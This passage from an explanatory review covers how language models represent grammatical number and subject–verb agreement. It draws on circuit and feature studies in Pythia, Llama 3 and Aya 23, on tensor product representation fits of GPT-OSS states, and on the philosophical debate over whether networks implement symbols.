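$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{G_{\text{singular}} - G_{\text{swapped}}}{G_{\text{singular}} - G_{\text{plural}}}$$

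If *G* is 3 for the singular sentence and −3 for the plural one, a swap that brings it to 0 has a sufficiency of 3/6, or 50%.

In the fully trained model, 18 neurons and one attention head capture most of the agreement signal. Grammatical number passes through that head along a single dimension. The circuit, found on sentences with prepositional phrases, also worked for other constructions and for Wikipedia sentences. Of the circuits described here, it comes closest to a single variable for number that a model copies from subject to verb.

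Pythia-1b reached 99.0% accuracy on these minimal pairs after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps and finished at 94.8%. The components responsible kept changing during training. Two attention heads carried grammatical number early on, and a different one did so later. The number of neurons at the subject that accounted for half of the effect fell from 42 at step 8,000 to 21 at step 18,000, then rose to 41 by step 50,000. Nearly the same accuracy can therefore come from a diffuse collection of neurons or from a compact circuit, and a score on minimal pairs would not show which.

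### Features and heads shared across languages

A part of a model that serves only English could be tied to English word forms, so Brinkmann and colleagues looked for features shared across languages. They studied the middle layer of two eight-billion-parameter models, Llama 3 (trained mostly on English) and Aya 23 (built for 23 languages). For each language, they trained a probe for each grammatical concept, such as number or gender. They then found the 32 autoencoder features that most influenced each probe's answer and compared these lists across languages.

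Depending on the concept, up to half of the features were shared across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. When the researchers removed every feature that was influential in at least two languages, the probes' average accuracy in Llama 3 fell to 61%. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%.

These figures describe what the probes depend on, but the model may depend on other features. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore also changed single features while the models translated between English, French, German and Turkish. Increasing a plural feature's activation, for example, could turn a singular translation into a plural one, usually without affecting tense or gender. The edits often worked, but not for every concept. They required activations larger than any in ordinary text, which sometimes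 made the output repetitive. Some features with a strong effect on the probes had little effect on the translations.

Grammatical concepts also overlapped in the features they used. On average, two grammatical values shared 13.9% of their multilingual features, but masculine and singular shared 40.6%. Many languages express these two values together, as French does in *il* ("he"), and the overlap suggests that the models partly store them as a combination.

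Attention heads also recur across languages. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) compared 29 languages in five model families. Each prompt gave a verb and a pronoun, and the model had to supply the matching present-tense form, as in "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: she". To find the important heads, the researchers copied each head's output from a prompt with one pronoun into a prompt with another and measured how much this restored the first prompt's verb ending. They repeated this in each language and correlated the results between languages.

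The heads involved were similar across languages whose verbs change with the subject, but matched much less well with those for languages like Chinese, whose verbs don't change. English is in between, since it has a distinct present-tense form only in cases like "she speaks". In those cases, the heads for English were more like those for the inflecting languages. This is good evidence that the overlap depends on the grammatical operation and not just the language.

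But the task is narrower than agreement in ordinary text. The prompt states that a conjugated form must follow. The subject is a pronoun close to the verb, with no attractor, so the model doesn't have to work out which noun is the subject. Gidi and colleagues also kept only prompts that the model answered correctly, and studied only attention heads. Their result shows a shared mechanism for turning person and number into a verb form, but doesn't show whether models also share a way of finding subjects.

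### How far these parts resemble symbols

These parts most resemble symbolic structure in how widely they apply. The plural-verb feature at Pythia-70m's output promotes "are", "have" and hundreds of ordinary verbs, as well as *sont* and *são*, the French and Portuguese for "they are". A list of English word pairs would not extend to other languages in this way. Pythia-1b's circuit also works for constructions that were not used to find it.

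The activations are graded, but they could still function as symbols. A computer stores each bit as a voltage that varies slightly, and its circuitry treats all voltages above a threshold alike. The question is whether a language model's later layers treat number the same way. In Pythia-70m, removing one plural feature typically moves the verb preference only part of the way to the singular. The model may add up degrees of plurality, or the autoencoder may have split one plural signal into several features, so that removing one leaves the others in place. Distinguishing these explanations would require varying the whole number signal gradually and checking whether the verb preference changes in proportion or switches abruptly.

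A more serious difference is that the features and units in these studies mix number with meaning, gender or general oddness, whereas a grammar's symbol for "plural" is the same for people and lamps and doesn't depend on gender. Some of this mixing comes from the tools, but the studies don't yet show how much.

Nearly all the parts that researchers have identified concern number, but an agreement rule also needs the notion of a subject. In transformers, researchers have used these methods to find the heads that carry the subject's number, but have not found what makes those heads attend to the subject. The clearest candidate for a part that tracks subjecthood is still unit 1150, in an LSTM from 2018.

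## Testing for role–filler structure in the vectors

Researchers have found neurons, features and attention heads that carry a plural signal from a subject to its verb. The signal helps only if the model also tracks which noun is plural. This is an instance of the binding problem, cognitive scientists' term for the question of how a network, usually the brain, links pieces of information that belong together, such as a word and its position.

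Adding up concept vectors does not record which noun is plural, so "the key to the cabinets" and "the keys to the cabinet" get the same code. A probe could always find "plural" in that code, but the model would still have no basis for choosing between "is" and "are".

### Multiplying words by positions

In 1987, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a solution called the tensor product representation. It assigns a vector to each filler, such as a word, and to each role, such as "subject". To bind a filler to a role, we multiply each entry of the filler's vector by each entry of the role's vector, which gives a table of numbers called the tensor product (written ⊗). The representation of a phrase is the sum of these tables.

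Suppose that a noun's vector has two entries. The first identifies the noun (2 for "key", −1 for "cabinet") and the second gives its number (−1 for singular, 1 for plural). The role vectors are (1, 0) for the subject and (1, 1) for the noun that modifies it. For "the key to the cabinets" we then have

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} \otimes (1, 0) + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \otimes (1, 1) = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

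The same calculation for "the keys to the cabinet" gives a different table:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \otimes (1, 0) + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} \otimes (1, 1) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Plain addition of the two noun vectors would have given (1, 0) for both phrases.

Reading a filler back out is called unbinding. To recover the subject, we need a vector whose dot product is 1 with the subject role and 0 with the modifier role. Here that vector is (1, −1). Multiplying it by the rows of the first table gives 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 2 and 0 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = −1, so the result is (2, −1), the vector for "key". For the modifier we use (0, 1), which picks out the second column, (−1, 1), the vector for "cabinets". Unbinding is exact as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

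Roles can also have parts. *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations* (2016) uses tensor products as roles, which is one way to express a position inside another position, such as "modifier of the modifier of the subject".

A hidden state is a list and not a table, and nobody expects its entries to be as tidy as these. McCoy and colleagues therefore add a matrix *W* and a constant vector *b*, which rearrange the table into a list of the right length:

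$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

*W* can rotate and stretch the space so that no single entry is interpretable, but a weighted sum of the entries can still recover each filler.

Linear probes could succeed on such a code because each noun's number is a weighted sum of the table's entries. In the example, the subject's number is the lower left entry minus the lower right one, which is −1 for "the key to the cabinets" and 1 for "the keys to the cabinet". The modifier's number is the lower right entry alone. A researcher could therefore train two probes and report two unrelated directions, even though both combine the same number code with different roles.

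*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* tested the same idea on whole words. The researchers fitted the formula to sentences like "the actor will see the chef" in three language models and three models that turn sentences into single vectors. They calculated probes for the subject, verb and object from the fitted formula, without training them on labels. These probes were about as accurate as ordinary trained ones, and the subject and object probes used the same word vectors. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) examined a model trained on the board game Othello. The researchers split the model's known linear probes into vectors for squares, vectors for colours and a matrix that combines them, and could recover the original probes from these parts.

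### Replacing a network's vectors with the formula

If a network's vectors have this structure, a researcher should be able to replace them with vectors calculated from the formula. McCoy and colleagues test this with a method they call DISCOVER. They first decide which fillers and roles an input contains. They then train the filler vectors, the role vectors, *W* and *b* to bring the formula's output as close as possible to the network's own vectors. Finally, they replace those vectors with the formula's output and run the rest of the network. The score, called approximation accuracy, is the share of test inputs for which the network still produces the whole correct output.

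A probe recovers only one property from a hidden state. DISCOVER has to rebuild all the information that the rest of the network needs, which is a much harder test.

They demonstrate the method on a small recurrent network that reverses lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. The letters are the fillers, but the roles could be defined in several ways. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends of the list, the formula reproduced the behaviour of ten separately trained networks with at least 99.98% accuracy. Counting only from the right did nearly as well and counting only from the left did poorly, which makes sense because the network has to output the last letter first. When all letters shared one role, which amounts to plain addition, the method failed.

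The failures show that the formula cannot fit just anything. The number of adjustable values does not explain its successes either. A scheme that defined each letter's role by its two neighbours had 729 roles, but in all twelve combinations of network type and task it did worse than a scheme with 21 roles that counted positions from both ends. The 21-role scheme's average accuracy was never below 97.3% in those combinations. When McCoy and colleagues trained networks to put letters in alphabetical order, a task for which the original order is irrelevant, plain addition fitted reasonably well.

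### What the state at a full stop contains

For language models, McCoy and colleagues began with the state at the full stop, which is the earliest state in a left-to-right model that can contain the entire sentence. They studied seven open models, from GPT-2 XL to a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, at five depths each. Since the state at a full stop has no single correct output, they trained a separate small transformer to reconstruct the preceding sentence from that state alone. They then gave this transformer the formula's version of the state.

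For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the formula with the roles subject, verb and object allowed perfect reconstruction in all seven models. The second set of sentences had passives, relative clauses and pairs of clauses, so a noun's position no longer revealed its grammatical role. For these sentences, roles based on a word's position counted from both ends of the sentence fitted substantially better than roles based on its place in the dependency tree.

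The comparison could have been unfair to syntax, because the small transformer had to output the words in order. McCoy and colleagues therefore trained new transformers to output a parse tree of the sentence instead. Word order still fitted better, and they conclude that the vectors for full stops mainly encode the sequence of words.

The small transformer sometimes reconstructed sentences better from the formula's versions of the states than from the real states. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters, it reconstructed 96% of the complex sentences from the formula's versions and 71% from the real states, although it had been trained only on real states. McCoy and colleagues infer that the real states follow the formula with some noise, which is part of their argument that networks only approximate symbol systems.

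The full-stop results are weak evidence about agreement. The simple sentences had only singular nouns and past-tense verbs, so they could not show how a model binds number to a subject. By the full stop, the model has also processed every verb in the sentence and may have little need to keep representing the grammatical subject. Finally, the newly trained network, not the language model, used the information.

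### GPT-OSS on six tasks

McCoy and colleagues addressed the last problem by testing whether GPT-OSS itself could work from the formula. Three of their six tasks were arithmetic, syllogisms, and predicting the output of short Python programs. The other three were changing English sentences from active to passive, from statements to questions, or from past to present tense. They replaced the state of every token in the problem at each of 25 layers, leaving only the fixed instructions and examples unchanged, and let GPT-OSS write its answer. This took more than 3,000 GPU hours.

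They compared five hypotheses about what each state contains. The table shows what each hypothesis implies for the state at "helped" in "The spy helped the poet".

| Hypothesis | Fillers and roles at "helped" |
|---|---|
| No structure | "The", "spy" and "helped", all with the same role |
| Word order, own word only | "helped" as third word |
| Word order, all words so far | "The", "spy" and "helped", each with its place in the sequence |
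| Task-specific, own word only | "helped" as verb |
| Task-specific, all words so far | "The" as the subject's article, "spy" as the subject noun and "helped" as the verb, each in relation to the verb |

The last hypothesis fitted best on all six tasks. GPT-OSS's own accuracy was 76% on syllogisms, 94% on passives and over 96% on the others. With the formula's states, its average accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of these figures, and the gap was largest on arithmetic. For the sentence tasks, the hypothesis that used word order with all words so far did only slightly worse.

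Under this best-fitting hypothesis, the verb's state contains the subject noun, labeled as the subject. With this information, which an agreement rule needs, the model can recover the subject's number at the verb even if another noun is closer.

### Moving a modifier and watching the verb

The tense-change task is the one that tests agreement. As in the earlier test with "my yak swam", the network had to work out the number of each verb from its subject. For the input "The important detective who recommended the astronauts recognized the tall detective", the correct verb is "recognizes", although the plural "astronauts" comes right before it.

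However, McCoy and colleagues left out the classic kind of attractor, such as "cabinets" in "the key to the cabinets". In their sentences, a noun in a prepositional phrase always has the same number as the noun before the phrase. They did this to avoid ambiguous phrases like "the detective by the astronauts who helped the doctor", where "who" could refer to the detective or the astronauts. The remaining attractors are inside relative clauses.

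With the formula, they could edit a word's role and leave the word itself alone. To move "polite" from the object to the subject in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtract one product from the state *h* and add another:

$$h' = h - W(f_{\text{polite}} \otimes r_{\text{object adjective}}) + W(f_{\text{polite}} \otimes r_{\text{subject adjective}})$$

They make edits of this kind at every layer and at every token whose state should change. GPT-OSS should then answer as if the input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". It did so in 98.0% of cases for adjectives, 89.2% for prepositional phrases and 95.8% for relative clauses.

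Moving a relative clause can change a verb's number. If "The economists stopped the tourist who admired the chef" is put in the present tense, "admired" becomes "admires", because its subject is "tourist". If the clause moves to "economists", the verb has to become "admire". The researchers changed which words had which roles but didn't edit the verb's number directly, and GPT-OSS supplied the plural form. If the nouns' numbers varied independently, about half of these moves would have needed a different verb form, so a success rate of 95.8% would have been impossible if the verb had kept its old number.

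Across the six tasks, they tried 31 kinds of edit, with 100 examples each, and succeeded in 90.3% of cases on average. Some edits replaced a word or a number, and others moved a letter from one Python list to another.

Limiting an edit to the token that changed made little difference when the edit replaced one word with another, but it reduced performance substantially when the edit changed a word's role. GPT-OSS therefore seems to store a word's identity mostly at its own token and its role across many tokens.

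### Is it structure or word order?

Word order fitted almost as well as syntax on the sentence tasks, so the edits might have worked by changing a word's place in the sequence. McCoy and colleagues tested this with pairs of edits that change word order in the same way but change structure differently. Moving "popular" from fifth to eighth place changes "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" into "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian", which takes the adjective from the subject's modifier to the object. The same move in "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" takes the adjective from the object to the object's modifier.

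They applied the edit made for one sentence type to the other. If only word order mattered, the swapped edits would work as well as the matching ones. The table gives the success rate on the tense task for each sentence type.

| Sentences with | Adjective moves | Matching edit | Swapped edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases | later | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Prepositional phrases | earlier | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.03, 0.07 |
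| Relative clauses | later | 0.98, 1.00 | 0.04, 0.38 |
| Relative clauses | earlier | 0.98, 1.00 | 0.39, 0.61 |

For prepositional phrases, the edits clearly depend on structure. For relative clauses, the swapped edits worked up to 61% of the time, so the roles in the formula are probably partly syntactic and partly positional. The results show that GPT-OSS distinguishes grammatical positions. But the sentences differ only in where an adjective belongs, which doesn't affect agreement, so the results don't show that the model uses the same distinctions to find a verb's subject.

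### Word and role combinations left out of the fit

A network could pass all these tests without combining words and roles in any general way. It could have one arbitrary vector for "scientist as subject", an unrelated one for "scientist as object", and so on for each pair. The formula can reproduce such a list if the filler and role vectors are long enough for every word and every role to have its own entry. Each pair then has its own cell in the table, and *W* can assign any vector to that cell.

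To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues withheld certain pairs while fitting the formula. For instance, they might fit it on sentences with "scientist" as an object but never as a subject, then test it on sentences with "scientist" as the subject. The formula works on these sentences only if the network's vector for the new pair follows from its vectors for the parts.

They compared the results with a demanding baseline. Suppose that a test sentence contains three withheld pairs, and that the network has no system for combining words with roles. At best, the formula puts all the other words in the right places and has three words left for three empty positions. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to arrange them, and one is right, so accuracy cannot exceed 1/6 on average. With *n* withheld pairs, the limit is

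$$\frac{1}{n!}$$

which is 1 for one pair, 1/2 for two, 1/6 for three and 1/24 for four. A single withheld pair therefore proves nothing, and the evidence comes from sentences with several.

McCoy and colleagues first checked the reasoning on two artificial networks whose structure they knew. One built its vectors with the tensor product, and the other had a random vector for each role–filler pair. DISCOVER worked well for both networks on pairs included in the fit, but only for the tensor-product network on withheld pairs.

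The formula passed the test for nearly all the real networks. For the full-stop states, it scored well above the baseline in all seven language models. For GPT-OSS, it scored clearly above the baseline on every task except arithmetic. In the runs McCoy and colleagues used to tune the method, the baseline for sentences with two withheld pairs was 0.5, and the formula scored 0.43 on arithmetic, 0.94 on syllogisms and 1.00 on the other four tasks, including the change of tense.

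Some of these results depended on a penalty that pushes the fit to use fewer entries in the filler and role vectors. In the three models used for tuning, accuracy on full-stop states with five withheld pairs was zero without the penalty and 0.86 to 0.90 with it, against a baseline below 0.01. Needing the penalty does not in itself undermine the results, because the penalty only stops the fit from using a separate cell for each pair and could not create a regularity that the network's vectors lack.

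For the tense task, they withheld six singular and six plural nouns from each noun position. But the formula treats each word form as one filler, so "astronaut" and "astronauts" have separate vectors. The formula would fit equally well whether or not the difference between those vectors resembled the difference between "key" and "keys". DISCOVER is therefore evidence that GPT-OSS binds nouns to roles, but the conclusion that it binds an abstract plural to them also depends on the evidence from probes and interventions.

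### The researchers' choice of roles

In the tense task, the researchers' own parsing rules labelled each word as subject noun, object adjective and so on before the fitting. The good fit shows that GPT-OSS's states are compatible with those labels, but it doesn't show how GPT-OSS identifies which noun is the subject. McCoy and colleagues make no claim about this because they want to describe the vectors, not the process that produces them.

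A successful formula may also include distinctions that the network doesn't make. A formula that counts positions from both ends would fit a network that counts only from the left, because the formula can ignore the extra information. The 1,130 roles for the tense task are therefore an upper limit on the distinctions that GPT-OSS makes in those sentences. The role edits are better evidence for specific distinctions, since they failed when the researchers used the wrong one.

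The fit also does not show that the network uses the tensor product itself. One alternative multiplies a filler's vector and a role's vector entry by entry, and another, circular convolution, mixes them into a vector of the same length. McCoy and colleagues point out that all the major schemes of this kind are special cases of their formula, given suitable vectors and a suitable *W*. *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018), which introduced the method, also tested the two alternatives directly on recurrent networks. With vectors of 20 entries, both failed. With 60 entries, entry-by-entry multiplication did about as well as the tensor product, and circular convolution succeeded with one of two suitable sets of roles. All these schemes bind by multiplication and combine by addition, and McCoy and colleagues claim only that the network does the same.

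All the sentences came from templates or small artificial grammars, with a limited vocabulary and a structure that a simple program could parse. Ordinary text has many constructions for which nobody could list the roles in advance. Only GPT-OSS went through the full set of tests. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* adds some evidence from OLMo 2 13B and Qwen3 8B by using the formula to replace one subject noun with another. The effects almost exactly matched those of copying in states from a real second sentence, with correlations above 0.999. But these edits changed only fillers, not roles, and the sentences again followed a fixed pattern.

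### A probe that fails on new nouns

An independent test of binding gave results that look less favourable. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, trained linear probes on three models with 12 to 27 billion parameters to tell whether a noun was the agent of an action, such as the doctor treating someone, or its patient, such as the nurse being treated. They used three pairs of nouns: doctor and nurse, teacher and student, driver and passenger. At the last token of the sentence, the probes were right about 98% of the time when the same nouns occurred in training. When the probes were trained on two pairs and tested on the third, accuracy fell to 28%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. At the noun itself, it was between 59% and 64%.

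If the models had one direction for "agent", the probes should have worked on the new nouns. A tensor product code has no such direction at the end of the sentence, though. There the difference between "doctor treats nurse" and "nurse treats doctor" is

$$(f_{\text{doctor}} - f_{\text{nurse}}) \otimes (r_{\text{agent}} - r_{\text{patient}})$$

and for the driver and the passenger, the first factor is a different vector, which may even point the opposite way. Whatever the vectors of all these nouns have in common, such as that they refer to people, cancels out in the subtraction. At the noun itself, nothing cancels, because the state contains one of the two nouns with one role or the other. A probe could then transfer partly through what the nouns share. The formula is thus compatible with both results, although they do not confirm it. Dawlah and colleagues attribute the below-chance result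 to the set-up of the probing test.

Agents are also not the same as subjects. In "The nurses were treated by the doctor", the doctor is the agent, but the verb agrees with "nurses". A model could keep track of who did what and still need a separate role for agreement.

### Compositional vectors without compositional behaviour

Networks often make errors when a known word appears in a new position, which they should not do if they combine words and roles systematically. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kim and Linzen, who trained networks to translate English sentences into representations of their meaning. When "hedgehog" had appeared only as a subject in training, the networks often made errors on sentences where it was an object.

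McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop systematic vectors only for the combinations it meets in training. They illustrate this with word2vec, an older model that stores one vector for each word in its vocabulary. Its vector for "queen" is roughly the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman". But if "queen" had never occurred in the training text, training would not have moved its vector there, however regular the vectors for other words were.

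The test with withheld pairs cannot show whether GPT-OSS has the same weakness. McCoy and colleagues withheld the pairs from the formula, but GPT-OSS's training data presumably included words like "scientist" and "librarian" in every grammatical position. Testing the network would require nouns that appeared only as objects in its training data, and then sentences in which those nouns are subjects and the verb has to agree with them.

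## From recoverable agreement to claims about symbols

A network can have regular, symbol-like vectors and still fail when a familiar word appears in a new position. Cognitive scientists were already arguing in the 1980s about what such successes and failures mean. Their positions are now competing interpretations of the evidence about agreement, and they rely on different tests among the four: abstraction, binding, use and extension.

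### The case for implemented symbols

In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network can match human thought only by implementing a symbol system, which would run on the network as a program runs on a computer. The argument, which Griffiths and colleagues summarise, starts from systematicity, the fact that human abilities come in families:

1. Anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs".
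2. A symbol system guarantees this, because it builds both sentences from the same symbols with the same rule.
3. A network without symbols offers no such guarantee, since training could teach it one sentence and not the other.
4. A network that reliably has the whole family of abilities must therefore contain a symbol system.

For agreement, the family includes "the key to the cabinets is", "the keys to the cabinet are" and the same phrases with any other nouns. The argument goes from extension, or how far the ability reaches, to the other three properties without using evidence from inside the network.

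The last step is the weak one. Steps 2 and 3 show that symbols are sufficient for systematic behaviour and that a network could lack such behaviour, but not that only symbols could produce it. Critics also replied that people are less systematic than the first step assumes.

Later results suggest that systematicity is a matter of degree. Griffiths and colleagues report that about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generates have a syntactic structure that appears nowhere in its training data, so the model does more than reuse stored patterns. But standard networks trained on perfectly systematic data often fail to generalise systematically, and they do better after practice on many related tasks.

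BERT's errors on rare verbs seem to count against an implemented rule, because a rule should apply regardless of frequency. A defender of the rule can answer that it is intact and that BERT has misclassified the verb form as singular or plural. Wei and colleagues' probing results support this answer for rare verbs, but not for verbs with one very common form. For those, the defender has to posit a bias that operates after the rule. This is reasonable, since people who have the rule also sometimes say "the key to the cabinets are." But with enough such additions, no pattern of errors would count against the rule, and only evidence from inside the network could.

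### The case for doing without symbols

The opposite position, elimination, goes back to Rumelhart and McClelland, whose networks of the 1980s included one for the English past tense. Eliminativists argue that transformers choose the right verb about as well as people do on many tests, even though their design contains no plural symbol, no slot for a subject and no agreement rule. Since a theory should not include things it can do without, they conclude that symbols are at best a summary of what the network does. McCoy and colleagues quote a 2010 paper in which McClelland and others call symbolic theories "occasionally useful but often misleading".

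This argument also relies on extension, but signs of incomplete abstraction give it further support. Word frequency affects BERT's verb predictions, editing one use of the German article *der* affects others, and some plural features respond mainly to people or mainly to objects. A theory with a single symbol for plural would not account for these effects.

However, the first premise is about the network's design, while the conclusion is about what the network contains after training. Nobody designed a number direction into Llama 3.1 or GPT-2 either, yet reversing it changes the verb. If a formula with fillers and roles can replace GPT-OSS's hidden states with little loss in performance, the roles explain something about the trained network, even if its designers didn't build them in.

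An eliminativist can still reply that the formula is an occasionally useful description, because it works on template sentences whose roles the researchers listed in advance and might fail on ordinary prose. This dispute is empirical, since the formula can be tested there.

The history of the past-tense network gives both sides reason for caution. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, recall that much of Pinker and Prince's 1988 critique concerned the odd sound units that the network used as input. The criticism was correct, but it did not identify a limit on networks in general, because later networks dropped those units.

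### Symbols as a limit

In 1988 Smolensky proposed a third view, which McCoy and colleagues now defend under the name limitivism. On this view, networks approach symbol systems in the limit, but any actual network realises one only approximately. McCoy and colleagues leave open whether the limit that matters is unlimited training, unlimited size, perfect numerical precision or the absence of noise. The view relies mainly on binding and use, and they support it with two results from their experiments on role–filler structure.

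The first is that their edits to GPT-OSS succeeded 90.3% of the time on average. A success rate this high means the symbols they targeted influence the output. But they argue that if GPT-OSS were an exact symbol system, the edits would have worked every time.

The shortfall has another possible source, because the edits use vectors that the researchers estimated. Moving a relative clause means changing many pairs of words and roles at once. If an edit needed five changes and each worked 98% of the time, the whole edit would work only about 90% of the time:

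$$0.98^5 \approx 0.90$$

Small errors in the estimated vectors, or a list of roles that differs slightly from the network's own, would lower the success rate even if the network's code were exact.

In the second result, the small transformer that reconstructs sentences from full-stop states did better with the formula's versions of those states than with the real ones it had trained on (96% against 71%). McCoy and colleagues infer that the real states contain a blurred symbolic structure, which the formula supplies in a sharper form.

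This is good evidence that the structure is in the states, since a decoder trained on them would not otherwise rely on it, but it is weaker evidence that the structure is only approximate. Suppose a model stores the subject's number exactly, as −1 or +1, and adds to the same entry a value for how plausible the whole sentence is. It also keeps the plausibility value in a second entry, so later layers can subtract it and recover the number without error. A small decoder that never learned to subtract would make mistakes on the real states. The formula builds a state by adding up a contribution from each word in its role, so it would largely miss a value that depends on how the words combine. Its states would therefore be easier for the decoder to read, even though the model's original code was exact.

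The deviations would support limitivism more clearly if they followed a pattern that an exact system could not produce. McCoy and colleagues leave open whether the deviations are noise or help networks combine rule-like and fuzzy aspects of language. For agreement, one could check whether edits fail more often for nouns that are rarely subjects, just as models choose the wrong verb more often when the verb form is rare.

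### Symbols as the problem to solve

A rule can describe what a system computes without describing how. In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of analysis. The computational level specifies the problem a system solves, the algorithmic level specifies the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level specifies the physical parts that carry them out. Griffiths and colleagues place symbols at the computational level.

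They reason that the case for symbols in the mind rested on behaviour such as combining ideas freely, producing new sentences and learning quickly. Neural networks now behave comparably when judged by the same standards, so this behaviour no longer shows that the mind's own processing is symbolic. Symbols still have a role because networks learn from text generated by systems with symbolic structure, such as grammars and programming languages.

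On this view, "give the verb the number of its subject" defines the right answer for every sentence, and a model approximates the rule if it usually gives that answer. This reveals little about the steps the model takes. For example, a program for the Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, can work upwards from the first two numbers or call itself to compute the two preceding ones, and the outputs are identical. Resnik (2026), in *Are Language Models Models?*, uses this example to argue that solving the same problem does not imply using the same mechanism.

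The position depends on behaviour, so almost no finding about hidden states could refute it. But it is incomplete, because abstraction, binding and use are questions about the algorithmic level. McCoy and colleagues say that symbols matter in a network's internal processing as well as in its training data. Griffiths and colleagues, including McCoy, expect the truth to lie somewhere between implementation and elimination and call for more work on mechanisms.

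McCoy describes an experiment that shows how a system can fit two descriptions at once, in a commentary published with Futrell and Mahowald's (2026) *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*. Researchers trained a network on many artificial languages that obeyed a formal theory of syllable structure. The network could then learn the syllable patterns of a new language from 100 examples, whereas standard networks needed 20,000. It could also learn languages that are impossible under the theory, but only with far more data. McCoy suggests treating the theory as the computational level of description and the network as the algorithmic level.

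### Regular and messy at once

Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language*, rejects the choice between rules and fuzzy statistics, arguing that language is both regular and messy and that language models can process it both ways. On this view, the models succeed partly because they move between the two kinds of processing as needed.

Agreement illustrates the first premise. In "A student is crossing the street", the verb can only be "is". But in "A group of students from New Zealand is/are crossing the street", either verb is possible, because "group" is singular in form and plural in meaning. A symbolic grammar can add a feature for nouns that denote several things, but Boleda doubts that discrete features can capture word meaning in general.

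The second premise depends on functions inside the network that are steep in one region and flat elsewhere. The function σ from the probe examples is one:

| Input | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of σ | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.993 | 0.998 |

Increasing the input from 0 to 1 changes the output by 0.23, while increasing it from 5 to 6 changes the output by less than 0.005. A network can therefore get nearly all-or-nothing behaviour from a continuous function by keeping its inputs far from zero, or graded behaviour by keeping them near zero.

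Boleda counts a model as near-symbolic for a construction if a small part of the network has a causal role in handling it. The 18 neurons and one attention head that Yao and colleagues found in Pythia-1b would qualify. This criterion is the test of use plus a requirement that the responsible part be small. But a small part need not be discrete, since a single neuron can respond in proportion to its input, and a code with just two values can be spread over every entry of a hidden state.

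Allowing for both kinds of processing also makes the position hard to refute unless it predicts where each occurs. The agreement examples suggest that a model should treat "student" as simply singular and place "group" between singular and plural. Researchers could check this in the hidden states and test whether the graded value for "group" determines how often the model prefers "are".

### Trained on strings

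Linguists have a dispute that overlaps with the older one. Futrell and Mahowald argue that language models learn real grammatical structure and can inform linguistics without replacing its theories. *Large language models are not about natural language* (Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues, 2025), one of 25 commentaries on their article, describes language models as "probabilistic models that analyse externalized" strings of words, flattened and without structure. It describes human language as a system in the mind that recursively builds hierarchical structures, which determine meaning. It concludes that language models may resemble this system but are not an instance of it.

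Two other commentaries differ from this one in emphasis. Futrell and Mahowald quote Murphy and colleagues as granting that models capture statistical regularities but saying that they "do not infer grammar the way humans do". According to Futrell and Mahowald, Rawski and Heinz question whether one can contrast a network's soft biases with the hard limits that linguists propose for children, since every learner can consider only certain hypotheses. In *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, Kodner, Payne and Heinz stress that children become fluent after exposure to several orders of magnitude less language than models receive.

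Futrell and Mahowald argue that many such objections wrongly assume that what a system learns from limits what it can represent. Critics conclude that models cannot represent grammar because models learn from the statistics of strings, which Chomsky showed in 1957 cannot characterise grammar. People learn language from sound, but nobody concludes that they represent only sounds.

A small probabilistic grammar makes the point concrete. It has three rules:

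- A sentence is a singular noun phrase followed by "is" (probability 0.6) or a plural noun phrase followed by "are" (0.4).
- A noun phrase is a noun of its own number with nothing after it (0.8), or such a noun followed by "to" and another noun phrase, which is singular (0.1) or plural (0.1).
- The noun is a form of "key" or of "cabinet", each with probability 0.5, and "the" comes before it.

The probability of the whole sentence "The key to the cabinets is" is then

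$$0.6 \times (0.1 \times 0.5) \times (0.8 \times 0.5) = 0.012$$

The probability is zero with "are", because no plural noun phrase begins with "the key". This grammar is both probabilistic and hierarchical, and it never produces an agreement error.

Now let *d* be the probability that the last noun of a phrase differs in number from its first. A noun with nothing after it contributes no difference. If the phrase inside has the same number as the first noun, the last noun differs with probability *d*, and if it has the other number, with probability 1 − *d*. So

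$$d = 0.1\,d + 0.1\,(1-d) = 0.1$$

and the verb matches the nearest noun in 90% of sentences. Right after "cabinets", "are" is six times as common as "is". A program that counted pairs of neighbouring words would choose "are" for "the key to the cabinets". A program that learned the probabilities given everything since the start of the sentence would choose "is".

"String statistics" can refer to either kind of probability. Chomsky's argument works against the first kind, and language models learn to estimate the second.

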